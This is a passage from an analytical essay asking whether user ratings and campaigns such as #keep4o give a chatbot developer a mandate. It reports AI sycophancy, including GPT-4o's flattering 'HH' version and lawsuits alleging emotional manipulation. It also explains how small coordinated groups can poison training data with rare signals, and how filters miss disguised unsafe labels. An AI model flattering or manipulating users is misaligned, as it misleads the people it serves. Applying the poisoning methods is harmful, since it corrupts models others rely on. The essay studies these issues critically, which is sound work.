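As far as anyone has shown, #keep4o was small, open and sincere. OpenAI owed its supporters a hearing, an explanation and some time to adjust, because they stood to lose the most from the decision and many were paying customers who had come to rely on the model. They were also asking for a menu option that everybody else could ignore. Their numbers matter little here, since a hundred people in the same position would have had nearly as good a claim.

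The campaign to keep GPT-4o deserved a hearing, but OpenAI could listen to it and still decide against it. Keeping an old model running costs money, and by late 2025 plaintiffs in several lawsuits had accused GPT-4o of manipulating its users' emotions.

A mandate requires more, because the campaign would have had to represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. Some supporters thought it did. Mint's *OpenAI accused of 'betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* quotes a post saying that the people, not OpenAI, decide the model's fate and that they "have already decided". Fewer than 24,000 signatures can't show that the campaign represented the users of a product with hundreds of millions of them. But the low usage figure didn't give OpenAI a mandate to remove the model either, because not choosing an old model from a menu, or not being able to, doesn't show that someone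 wants it removed.

OpenAI never acted as if it had to obey the campaign. It gave in to the protest in August but refused much the same protest in February. In between, it treated the complaints as information about customers it had misjudged, and it later treated usage data as more recent information.

Whether the campaign could justify a change also depended on who the change would affect. Bringing GPT-4o back as an option changed ChatGPT only for people who selected it. When OpenAI used the same feedback to shape GPT-5.1's default personality, it changed the product for everyone, including people who had been glad to see GPT-4o go. The campaign's wishes were a good reason to restore the option, but they were only one group's opinion about the new default. Coyne, however, would leave a matter of tone to the company anyway.

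### Small groups and rare signals

The #keep4o campaign tried to persuade OpenAI in public. A group can also try to change a model without persuading anyone, by altering the data the company trains it on. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithmic collective action and gives a formula for when it works.

In their model, a company trains a classifier, a program that puts a label on each item it receives. A fraction α of users forms a group. Each member adds an agreed signal to an item, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and attaches the label that the group wants. The group's success S is the probability that the trained classifier gives that label to an ordinary item once someone adds the signal. If the classifier always picks the most common label for the items it has seen, then

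S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. Δ measures how far, at worst, the group's label trails the most common label in that data, as a difference between their shares. It runs from 0, if the group's label is already the most common, to 1, if a single other label always appears instead. A less accurate classifier weakens the guarantee. (Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of the formula in 2024, and Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) restate it in *Sync or Sink*.)

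A rare signal helps because the group has to outnumber only the ordinary items that carry it. Suppose the group is 0.1 percent of users and Δ is 1, the hardest case. If one ordinary item in 10,000 carries the signal, the group is guaranteed to succeed at least 90 percent of the time. If one in 100 carries it, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The group would then have to be about 9 percent of users to get the same guarantee. The raw-milk association's 250 votes worked for a similar reason, since hardly anyone else had rated the subject.

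Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each résumé with skills. Members who could change both the text and the labels needed fewer than a hundred altered résumés for near-perfect success, while those who could change only the text needed a few hundred. The group does worse against strong competition, and *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) likewise finds that a signal is harder to plant where other labels are already far more common.

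A group's discipline can matter more than its size. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members making mistakes, such as using the wrong character or misplacing it. In some cases, the success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to under 60. A group of 0.25 percent of users in which 10 percent of members made mistakes did better than a group twice that size in which 40 percent did. A model's behaviour after such a campaign is therefore a poor guide to how much support the campaign had.

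Rousseau's advice about multiplying factions has a mathematical counterpart. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to several groups acting at once. Each group's guaranteed success rate falls when rivals put different labels on the same signal. For example, a group of 0.2 percent of users whose signal appears in one ordinary item in 10,000 is guaranteed to succeed about 95 percent of the time when acting alone. That guarantee falls to about 45 percent if a rival half its size uses the same signal for a different label, but stays at about 95 percent if the rival uses its own signal.

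Having many factions therefore helps only when they disagree about the same thing. A food-safety group might counter the milk producers, but archers who want help with long shots would not. The producers and the archers could each get their way on their own subject without anyone else noticing.

### What the data cannot settle

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because people are legitimately using their own data to pursue their own interests, but say it is technically close to research on data poisoning. The secret words that planted backdoors in earlier experiments are signals that almost never occur in ordinary data, and the formula has no term for whether a signal is used legitimately.

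Suppose skilled freelancers think a platform underrates them, and agree to add a rare character to their résumés so that it will label them as skilled. A ring of unqualified applicants could add the same character to get the same label. The size of the group, the rarity of the signal and the guarantee of success would be the same in both cases. To tell the groups apart, the platform would have to find out whether their members could do the work.

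An example from Battiloro and colleagues raises the same difficulty. A city uses a classifier to recommend improvements for each neighbourhood. Residents of a waterfront district document chronic flooding, then edit their records so that the classifier recommends rain gardens. Another district could invent its floods and submit the same words, and an official would have to visit both districts to tell them apart.

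*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) describes a related tactic that real workers have used. In a campaign called #DeclineNow, drivers for the delivery company DoorDash refused low-paying orders together so that its algorithm would raise the pay. They acted on a system already in use and did not need the company to retrain it. But if a competitor had paid people to sign up and refuse the same orders, DoorDash's records could have looked much the same.

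### Four possible criteria

If a campaign and an attack look the same in the data, the difference must lie in who takes part and how they behave. The four obvious candidates are false identity, insincerity, secrecy and disproportionate weight.

| Case | False identity | Insincerity | Secrecy | Disproportionate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's 7.7 million comments on net neutrality | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
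| #keep4o | Not shown | Not shown | No | Yes |
| Drivers refusing low-paid orders | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Milk producers answering an open appeal | No | Perhaps some | No | Yes |
| Voters backing their second choice to keep out a third candidate | No | In a sense | Yes, by law | No |
| Workers quietly organizing a union | No | No | Yes | No |

A small group's ratings can carry disproportionate weight without any misconduct. Before the milk producers did anything, 400 of a million raters had settled how the chatbot would talk about raw milk, without organizing. The imbalance comes from the way training uses ratings. A rule against disproportionate weight would also condemn any small group that succeeded, much as some people call a campaign "brigading" only when they dislike the result. Still, disproportionate weight limits what a group can authorize, because 250 people, however honest,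 can't consent for everyone else who uses the chatbot.

Secrecy does not make feedback invalid either. Secret ballots protect voters, and workers planning a union often keep quiet until their employer can no longer easily dismiss them. But hidden coordination can mislead a developer that treats ratings as evidence, because 250 similar ratings can look like 250 separate judgments when they may all repeat one newsletter. Hidden payments also conceal a reason to doubt that the raters mean what they say. A developer can fairly expect organizers to disclose a campaign and who paid for it. If they don't, the developer can give the ratings less weight as evidence about facts, but the raters are still real people who may want what they say they want.

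Insincerity matters more, but only in some channels. A voter who backs a second choice has still made a choice, and a driver who refuses an order has still refused it, whatever their reasons. But a developer uses a rating as a report of what the rater thought of an answer. If a milk producer thinks the warning is sensible but marks it down because the association asked, the report is false, and the claim that ratings give a mandate depends on such reports being true. Insincerity is therefore a valid objection to ratings, but only to those from members who misreport. This criterion is also hard to apply. A producer might believe the warning is accurate and sincerely want it removed for the sake of the business, and a developer can't tell from a thumbs-down whether the producer is judging the warning's accuracy or expressing that wish.

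False identity is the clearest defect. Someone with five hundred accounts adds 499 people who don't exist, and a company that signs a stranger's name to a comment speaks for that person without permission. Both are wrong even if the cause is good. A pseudonym is harmless as long as the person behind it is counted once. Posting often is also harmless unless someone counts posts as people, as a careless reader of Lai's figures might. A false identity makes the count wrong but doesn't invalidate any argument submitted under it.

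Because the charge of false identity is so damaging, it is a convenient way to dismiss a campaign. Wu found #keep4o supporters objecting that people had called them fake accounts or spam. Outsiders can rarely prove or refute the charge. The developer can at least look for signs that one person is running many accounts, and should do so before discarding ratings from people who may simply have organized.

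## Would the total be a mandate if nobody manipulated it?

Suppose the developer removes every fake account and paid vote, and confirms that each remaining rating came from a different person who meant it. The total would still be a mandate only if the raters knew what they were deciding and represented the people affected, the developer combined their ratings fairly, and people could contest the result. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is close to this situation, because ordinary users supplied the feedback and nobody has found any sign of a campaign.

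### Version HH

OpenAI had relied on users' choices for some time before that update. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT asked people to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method scored hardly any better on the company's internal science and reasoning tests, but the model was popular with users. Engineers therefore kept using the method in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

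For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, kept a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried them on a small share of users. One version, which staff called HH, did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

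The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off, because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss this sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them to please them. But OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal tests. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against HH's good results, though its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because the users who had tried it liked it.

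The public reaction was very different. When a user mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then spent about 24 hours returning users to the March version. Altman soon acknowledged that this version was also too flattering, but going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5 later reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds.

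Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its published explanation, OpenAI put only part of the blame on user feedback. Neither account describes a test that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from ratings.

Users gave opposite verdicts on HH within a few days, and OpenAI had to decide which to believe. This complicates the answer a defender of the mandate claim might give, that users corrected the mistake themselves by complaining. The people who complained in public were unusually vocal and may not have been typical, and nobody has published a poll of what most users thought of HH. If OpenAI had gone by its test results alone, it would have kept the model.

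### Rating an answer and choosing a default

In April 2025, people who pressed thumbs-up on single answers helped to make ChatGPT more flattering for everyone, without anyone asking for their agreement.

Many of the users who gave the feedback might have refused to approve a change in the AI's values if asked. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that people say they want an accurate and honest AI but, in the moment, reward answers that agree with them. They conclude that developers should treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits that no amount of approval can override.

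Good experimental evidence shows that people like flattery that does them no good. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Even one flattering interaction made people up to 28 percent less willing to apologize or repair the relationship, yet they preferred the flattering models. The other people in those conflicts, who might have been owed an apology, did not rate the models.

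This doesn't prove that people would reject flattery if they thought about it. Many supporters of #keep4o had thought about it at length and still wanted their warm, agreeable model back. Kazeev and Phan assume that what people say they want on reflection should count for more than what they choose in the moment, and a defender of ratings could dispute that. But a developer can't settle the question from the ratings, because they don't show whether a person who chose flattery would be ashamed of wanting it.

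People may also want something for themselves that they wouldn't choose for everybody. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what people write to chatbots after receiving an answer. In two large collections of conversations, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than prompts picked at random. When the researchers read examples, they found people praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Someone who tricks a chatbot into giving harmful instructions may be sincerely pleased with the answer and still not want the chatbot to give it to other people.

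Voters are often badly informed about policy, and elections still count, but voters do know that an election is taking place and which office it will fill. Raters may know in general that the company learns from their ratings, but they have no list of the values under consideration and can't tell which of them a particular rating will affect.

Even if pressing a feedback button doesn't authorize a change, continuing to use the product might. John Locke made the classic argument for tacit consent in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He thought that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads thereby agrees to obey its government. By the same reasoning, people who keep using ChatGPT after an update have accepted the update.

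Locke's argument about tacit consent isn't enough to give a developer a mandate. He held that tacit consent obliges people to obey the law while they remain in the country, but only an express promise makes them members of the society. By analogy, people who keep using a chatbot may have agreed to follow the company's terms, but they haven't joined a body that can choose values for others.

In his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume attacked the argument that people consent to a government by staying in its country. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages can't leave, so his staying doesn't show that he consents. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who supposedly accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. This objection is weaker for chatbot users, since most can open a rival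 product in a minute. It still applies to people whose employer chose the chatbot, and perhaps to those who depend on one.

A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), set out when silence counts as consent. In his example, the chairman of a company's board announces that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody does, so the members have agreed to the change. Their silence counts because, unlike Locke's traveller on the highway, they know it will be taken as agreement, have a definite time in which to object, and can object easily and with little harm to themselves.

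Silence from ChatGPT's users about the April 2025 update would have been weak evidence that they consented to it. Objecting was easy enough, but Altman announced the update by posting that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality, and OpenAI later admitted that it had included too little detail in its release notes. It has since promised to explain even subtle changes. If it also described each change in advance and set a date for objections, users' silence would be better evidence of their consent, but it still couldn't count as consent from people who don't use ChatGPT.

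### Fifty-five against forty-five

Raters who knew exactly what they were deciding would still disagree, so the developer would need a rule for combining their ratings. RLHF already uses one, the Borda count, in which each voter in effect gives an answer one point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to many people's pooled comparisons rank the answers by Borda count, as they do the models on Chatbot Arena.

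Suppose 100 users rank three answers to a question about raw milk. Answer A has no warning, B has a one-line warning, and C has a long lecture.

| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A (no warning) | B (one line) | C (lecture) |
| 45 | B (one line) | C (lecture) | A (no warning) |

A would beat either B or C by 55 to 45 in a head-to-head vote, but B wins the Borda count. A gets two points from each of the 55 users who prefer it and none from the other 45, for a total of 110. B gets one point from each of the 55 and two from each of the 45, for a total of 145, and C gets 45.

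A reward model gives the same result if users compare each pair equally often. When the scores fit as well as they can, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average. B wins 45 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 72.5 percent. A wins 55 percent of its comparisons with each of the others. B must therefore score higher, and the best fit puts it about 0.53 above A, which implies that 63 percent of users prefer B to A, though only 45 percent do. If the developer then trains a language model on these scores, with a β of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the model at the optimum gives B, the one-line warning, about 200 times as often as A, no warning.

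This may well be the better outcome, since nobody ranks the one-line warning last, while 45 users rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over answers with stronger but narrower support. Critics reply that it also favours bland ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the standard complaint that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other head to head. Both majority rule and the Borda count have respectable defenders, but users didn't choose between them, and hardly any know there was a choice, which is a problem for the claim that the total is a mandate.

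The developer can change the winner without meaning to. Some developers first reduce all the ratings of each pair of answers to one label, the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so the chatbot now drops the warning, even though the 100 users' preferences haven't changed.

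The result also depends on which options are on the list. If users had compared only A and B, A would have won by 55 to 45. B wins because C is on the list, although every user likes C less than B. Parties and laws determine who is on an election ballot, but in RLHF the developer's own model usually writes the answers, and it may write the same one many times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues warn that such near-copies can change the scores even though they add no information about what people want.

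The proof about the Borda count assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers and a separate score for each answer. Real training differs in ways that can help or hurt. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF does respect majorities if a single person labels each comparison. That assumption fits much real data, since two people seldom see the same pair of answers, but it also means that the majority recorded for each pair is only one person's choice.

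Halpern and colleagues also describe a proof that a reward model can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers. The same parameters determine all of the model's scores, so settings that fit most comparisons well may rank a particular pair backwards. The proof doesn't show that such failures are common, but a voting rule that could reject a unanimous choice would be hard to defend in any election.

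Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students in the United States on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from poorer families. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention it less often. This saves the majority a little time but may deprive the minority of a chance to afford college. The researchers call the students' incomes hidden context, meaning information that influences the ratings but is never given to the reward model.

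More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always determine from comparisons alone which option is best for people on average. For example, responses could split 50 to 50 whether people are indifferent between two answers or bitterly and evenly divided. The researchers acknowledge that giving extra weight to strong feelings is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

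Their experiment shows how pooling can produce a result that none of the raters had in mind. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgments scored the unsafe answer higher 52 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on the harm judgments and 25 percent for one trained on both. The raters had sincerely answered two different questions, and pooling their answers set a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody had asked them about.

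### A panel of 145

A chatbot's answers affect people who never rate them. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call everyone affected stakeholders and note that some, such as small children, would need others to speak for them. Children who drink raw milk because of a chatbot's answer are an example. Even among users, raters select themselves, and fewer than a third of BlenderBot 3's users rated anything.

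This would matter little if a representative group gave much the same ratings. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether it does. Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lottery, as for a jury or a citizens' assembly. They started with PRISM, a public dataset in which people from several countries scored chatbot answers and gave details such as their age, religion and education. They drew a panel of 145 from its 1,394 raters by lottery, using quotas so that the panel roughly matched American adults on seven characteristics.

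They then used DPO to train copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different parts of the data. One copy learned only from the panel. Another learned from everyone, with each rater weighted in proportion to their chance of getting onto the panel. A third learned from a subset of 230 raters that PRISM's creators had already marked as representative of the United States.

As a standard of comparison, the researchers used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, for 15,000 rankings in total. In the table, a model gets four points for ranking first and none for ranking last.

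| Trained on | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No ratings | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the unweighted model trained on everyone, the panel's model won 61.8 percent of the time and the weighted model won 52.0 percent. The five ranked in the same order for two smaller language models.

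So changing which honest raters are used can noticeably change a model, but it is less certain that the panel's model did better because the panel was representative. Sana and colleagues proved that the weighted model has the same training objective as the average of all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If representation explained the panel's success, the weighted model should have shared much of it, but it barely improved on the unweighted one. Luck in which panel was drawn may explain part of the difference. Repetition may explain another part, because the researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went through its data about 20 times and the full-pool models only twice. When the researchers trained the two models with less data for fewer steps, the models still ranked in the same order. A model trained on 145 randomly chosen raters would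 have been a better check, but none of the five models was trained that way.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. And GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the result depends on how it interpreted the 75 principles. These doubts about the method don't help a developer who treats self-selected raters as representative of all its users, because the developer would have to show that other raters would have led to much the same model.

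### What elections can authorize

A defender of the mandate claim can fairly object that elections have the same faults. Voters are poorly informed, many people don't vote, and a different voting rule might have produced a different winner. If elections still confer mandates, perhaps ratings do too.

The political scientist Robert Dahl denied that elections confer mandates of this kind. In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), he accepted that winning an election gives an American president the legal authority of the office, but rejected the further claim that voters have endorsed the president's policies. A ballot records a choice between candidates who each hold dozens of positions, but not why the voter made it. Before scientific opinion polls, nobody could know what a majority had meant by its vote. Polls since then have often shown that people voted for a winner for reasons other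 than his policies. When Ronald Reagan won in 1980 with just over half of the popular vote, his running mate announced mandates for several things, but Dahl thought the result didn't support them.

A million ratings of answers about raw milk would be better evidence of how people want a chatbot to treat that subject than a presidential election is of what voters want on any single policy. But a thumbs-up, like a vote, doesn't record the reason for it, and ratings lack the part of an election's authority that Dahl did not dispute. A constitution determines in advance what office an election fills and for how long, while no comparable rule gives anyone the power to set a chatbot's values because they were rated highly.

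William Riker went further in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), arguing that voting can't reveal a popular will at all. Different fair rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, so the result partly reflects the rule. People also vote strategically, and whoever controls the agenda can influence the outcome, so an observer can't infer what people wanted from the result. Riker still valued elections because they let citizens remove bad rulers.

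Conitzer and colleagues give an example of the kind of case that worried him. Twenty-three voters rank three options.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Each option wins under a different voting rule. The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated first because it has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majority preference between each pair of options. Most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, which makes a cycle. The method drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

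Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that such cases are rare outside textbooks. He reexamined the historical votes in which Riker claimed to have found circular majorities, and argued that in nearly all of them Riker had misread the evidence or guessed at preferences nobody could know. Mackie thought real people's preferences are similar enough that any reasonable rule usually picks the same winner. If he is right, we can learn something about what the public wants from an election.

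Mackie's reply supports the mandate claim only where a similar regularity holds for ratings. It surely holds on some questions, since the choice of rule hardly matters when nine users in ten prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. But an election usually has a few candidates, whom the public has discussed for months, while a chatbot can answer the same question in countless ways that almost nobody has compared or discussed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a mathematical result that circular majorities become almost certain as the number of raters grows. Mackie criticized similar results about elections for assuming preferences more scattered than real ones. A developer could test which view fits its own ratings by applying several rules and seeing whether the winner changes. If it does, claims about what users want on that question are meaningless.

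### The case for counting ratings anyway

The mandate claim therefore fails even when every rater is real and honest, so manipulation isn't its main problem. But a defender can give up the word "mandate" and still make a strong case for aggregate feedback by comparing it with the likely alternative, the judgment of a few people at one company.

Ratings come from people in many countries and occupations, who use a chatbot for things its designers never imagined. Conitzer and colleagues expect input from a wider range of people to make a system fairer, reduce the chance of missing something important, and make more people willing to accept the result. Ratings are also cheap to collect, because users provide millions of them a day without pay.

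A developer can also indulge its own taste more easily than it can ignore numbers. An employee who dislikes a popular feature can always find a principle to justify removing it. But the company has to explain a fall in the ratings, and it loses money if users start to leave. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

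That memo also shows the weakness of the defence. The company paid attention to those numbers while it was under heavy pressure from competitors, and it would have had the same reason to if users had been wrong about what was good for them. In April 2025, the people who relied on taste were right about HH and the numbers were misleading, but one episode doesn't prove that taste is generally the better guide. When designers' taste is wrong, there may be no public outcry, because the people who would have objected never learn what the model could have been like. A developer without ratings would know less about its users and would probably treat them worse.

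## Can filters, identity checks and better voting rules repair the claim?

Developers have good reasons to keep using ratings, so researchers have looked for ways to protect ratings from abuse. A developer can delete feedback that looks hostile, combine the rest by a rule that gives people no reason to lie, or check that each rater is a separate person. These measures might restore the two conditions that manipulation damages most directly, which are that raters are distinct people and that they report sincerely. Raters would still need to be told what they are deciding, and people who never rate would still have no say.

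### Filtering out trolls

Many hostile people talked to Meta's BlenderBot 3 in 2022. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tested whether software could tell such users from helpful ones. Their paper, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, introduced SafetyMix, a benchmark in which a classifier has to learn from users' labels whether a sentence is safe or unsafe.

The researchers took sentences that paid workers had already labelled and divided them among simulated users, about ten sentences each. "Helpers" kept the correct labels, and "trolls" reversed 80 percent of theirs. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 of the sentences, then tested it on 1,000 others with correct labels. The error rate was 4 percent when all the users were helpers and 31 percent when half were trolls.

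The main filters compare users' labels with a model's predictions. The researchers split the training sentences into several parts and, for each part, trained a model on the other parts and had it predict the labels. One filter deletes every label that disagrees with the prediction. Another deletes everything from any user whose labels disagree too often. A combined filter deletes everything from the worst users, then deletes suspect labels from everyone else.

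The table gives the classifier's error rate after each filter, for several kinds of troll. The last column shows the error rate with a perfect filter, which the researchers could work out only because they knew which labels were wrong.

| What the hostile half does | No filter | Suspect labels deleted | Suspect users deleted | Combined | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
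| Reverses most labels on difficult sentences | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Labels carelessly | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Submits only unsafe text, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter works well in every row except the last, where it does worse than no filter. The trolls in that row submitted unsafe sentences that are hard to recognize, for instance because they contain no swear words. The researchers suspect that the filters failed partly because the training data contained no correctly labeled sentences of that kind. A developer would face a similar problem if a campaign targeted a subject that hardly anyone else had rated. Deleting suspect users gave the worst result in this test, even though every label it deleted was a troll's.

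The combined filter also deleted many correct labels. Against ordinary trolls it caught 83 percent of the hostile labels, but only 54 percent of the labels it deleted were hostile. If about 80 of the 200 labels were wrong, as one would expect from such trolls, it deleted about 66 of those and nearly 60 correct ones, almost half of all the correct labels. That loss is acceptable if the goal is a better classifier, but it seriously weakens the mandate claim, because a developer that throws out so much sincere feedback can't say that the result expresses what its users reported.

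Ju and colleagues also tried a user-based filter on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 conversations. It identified poor messages better than a filter that evaluated each message alone. But the test covered only what people wrote to the chatbot, not how they rated its replies.

Later work at Meta showed that feedback from a mixed public can be useful. Xu and colleagues trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on real conversations and ratings, and took measures against hostile input. Evaluators judged 94.4 percent of its responses good, compared with 85.3 percent for the original. The reward model was trained on paid workers' judgments as well as users' ratings, so the improvement doesn't show what the ratings would have achieved alone.

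More recent filters try to measure how much attention a user is paying. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider the screens on which ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. They propose taking the two answers from different models, one known to be stronger. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than chance, while people who click at random should pick it half the time. In their model,

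P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the probability that a fully attentive user picks the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The developer estimates η from each user's record and trains only on the labels of attentive users. Cai and Li report that this improved the trained model.

The developer can't tell from the record alone how attentive a user is. A user who picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time might be fully attentive while μ is 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) while μ is 1. The developer therefore has to supply μ, and Cai and Li suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons that engineers or language experts have labelled.

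Screening the content of training data also has limits. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful data can be written to look harmless.

### Rules that make honesty pay

A developer could combine ratings with a strategyproof rule instead of trying to catch liars. Under such a rule, nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want.

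The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem severely limits which rules can be strategyproof. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in the 1970s. It makes these assumptions:

- There are at least two voters, and each ranks all the options.
- Voters may have any ranking whatever.
- The rule picks exactly one winner and doesn't use chance.
- At least three of the options can win.

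Every such rule except a dictatorship leaves at least one situation in which a voter would do better by lying, though such situations may be rare. In a dictatorship, one particular voter always gets their favourite of the options that can win.

Under the Borda count, which RLHF roughly follows, such a lie can change the winner. In the earlier example with 100 users, a one-line milk warning beat the no-warning option by 145 points to 110, although 55 users preferred no warning. If 35 of those 55 pretend to prefer the long lecture, which they like least, to the one-line warning, the one-line warning loses a point for each of them and the two options tie at 110. If one more person tells the same lie, the no-warning option wins.

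A voting rule can be strategyproof when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. With only two options, a simple majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can't help the one you prefer. With more options, a rule can still be strategyproof if people's preferences are restricted in certain ways. Suppose a developer asks people how prominent the milk warning should be, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each person likes a result less the further it is from their own ideal. Then choosing the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is strategyproof.

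Ten honest users give ratings of 50, 55, 60, 60, 65, 65, 70, 70, 75 and 80. The mean and median are both 65. The user who wants 50 now exaggerates and reports 0.

| Ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Ten honest ratings | 65 | 65 |
| One person reports 0 instead of 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Ten honest ratings plus eleven fake ratings of 0 | 31 | 0 |

Under the mean, lying moved the result five points towards what the liar wanted. The median didn't move, because the liar was already on the low side of it and going lower doesn't change which ratings are in the middle. The liar could move the median only by reporting a number above it, which can only push the result further from 50. (With an even number of ratings, the rule has to take one of the two middle values. Averaging them would sometimes reward exaggeration.)

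The last row shows why a better voting rule doesn't stop fake accounts. A strategyproof rule such as the median protects the result from a person who lies about a preference, but not from one who casts eleven votes. Once more than half the ratings are fake, whoever controls them can set the median to any value they like, while honest users still have some influence on the mean.

### What honesty costs in RLHF

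Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined methods that estimate what each rater wants and choose the model's behaviour based on those estimates. They showed that two existing methods, one that aims for the highest total satisfaction and one that protects the least satisfied rater, are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

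Their example for the first method has two raters and two answers. Answer A is worth 0.5 to each rater. Answer B is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. If both are honest, A wins by 1.0 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends that A is worthless, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, so the first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

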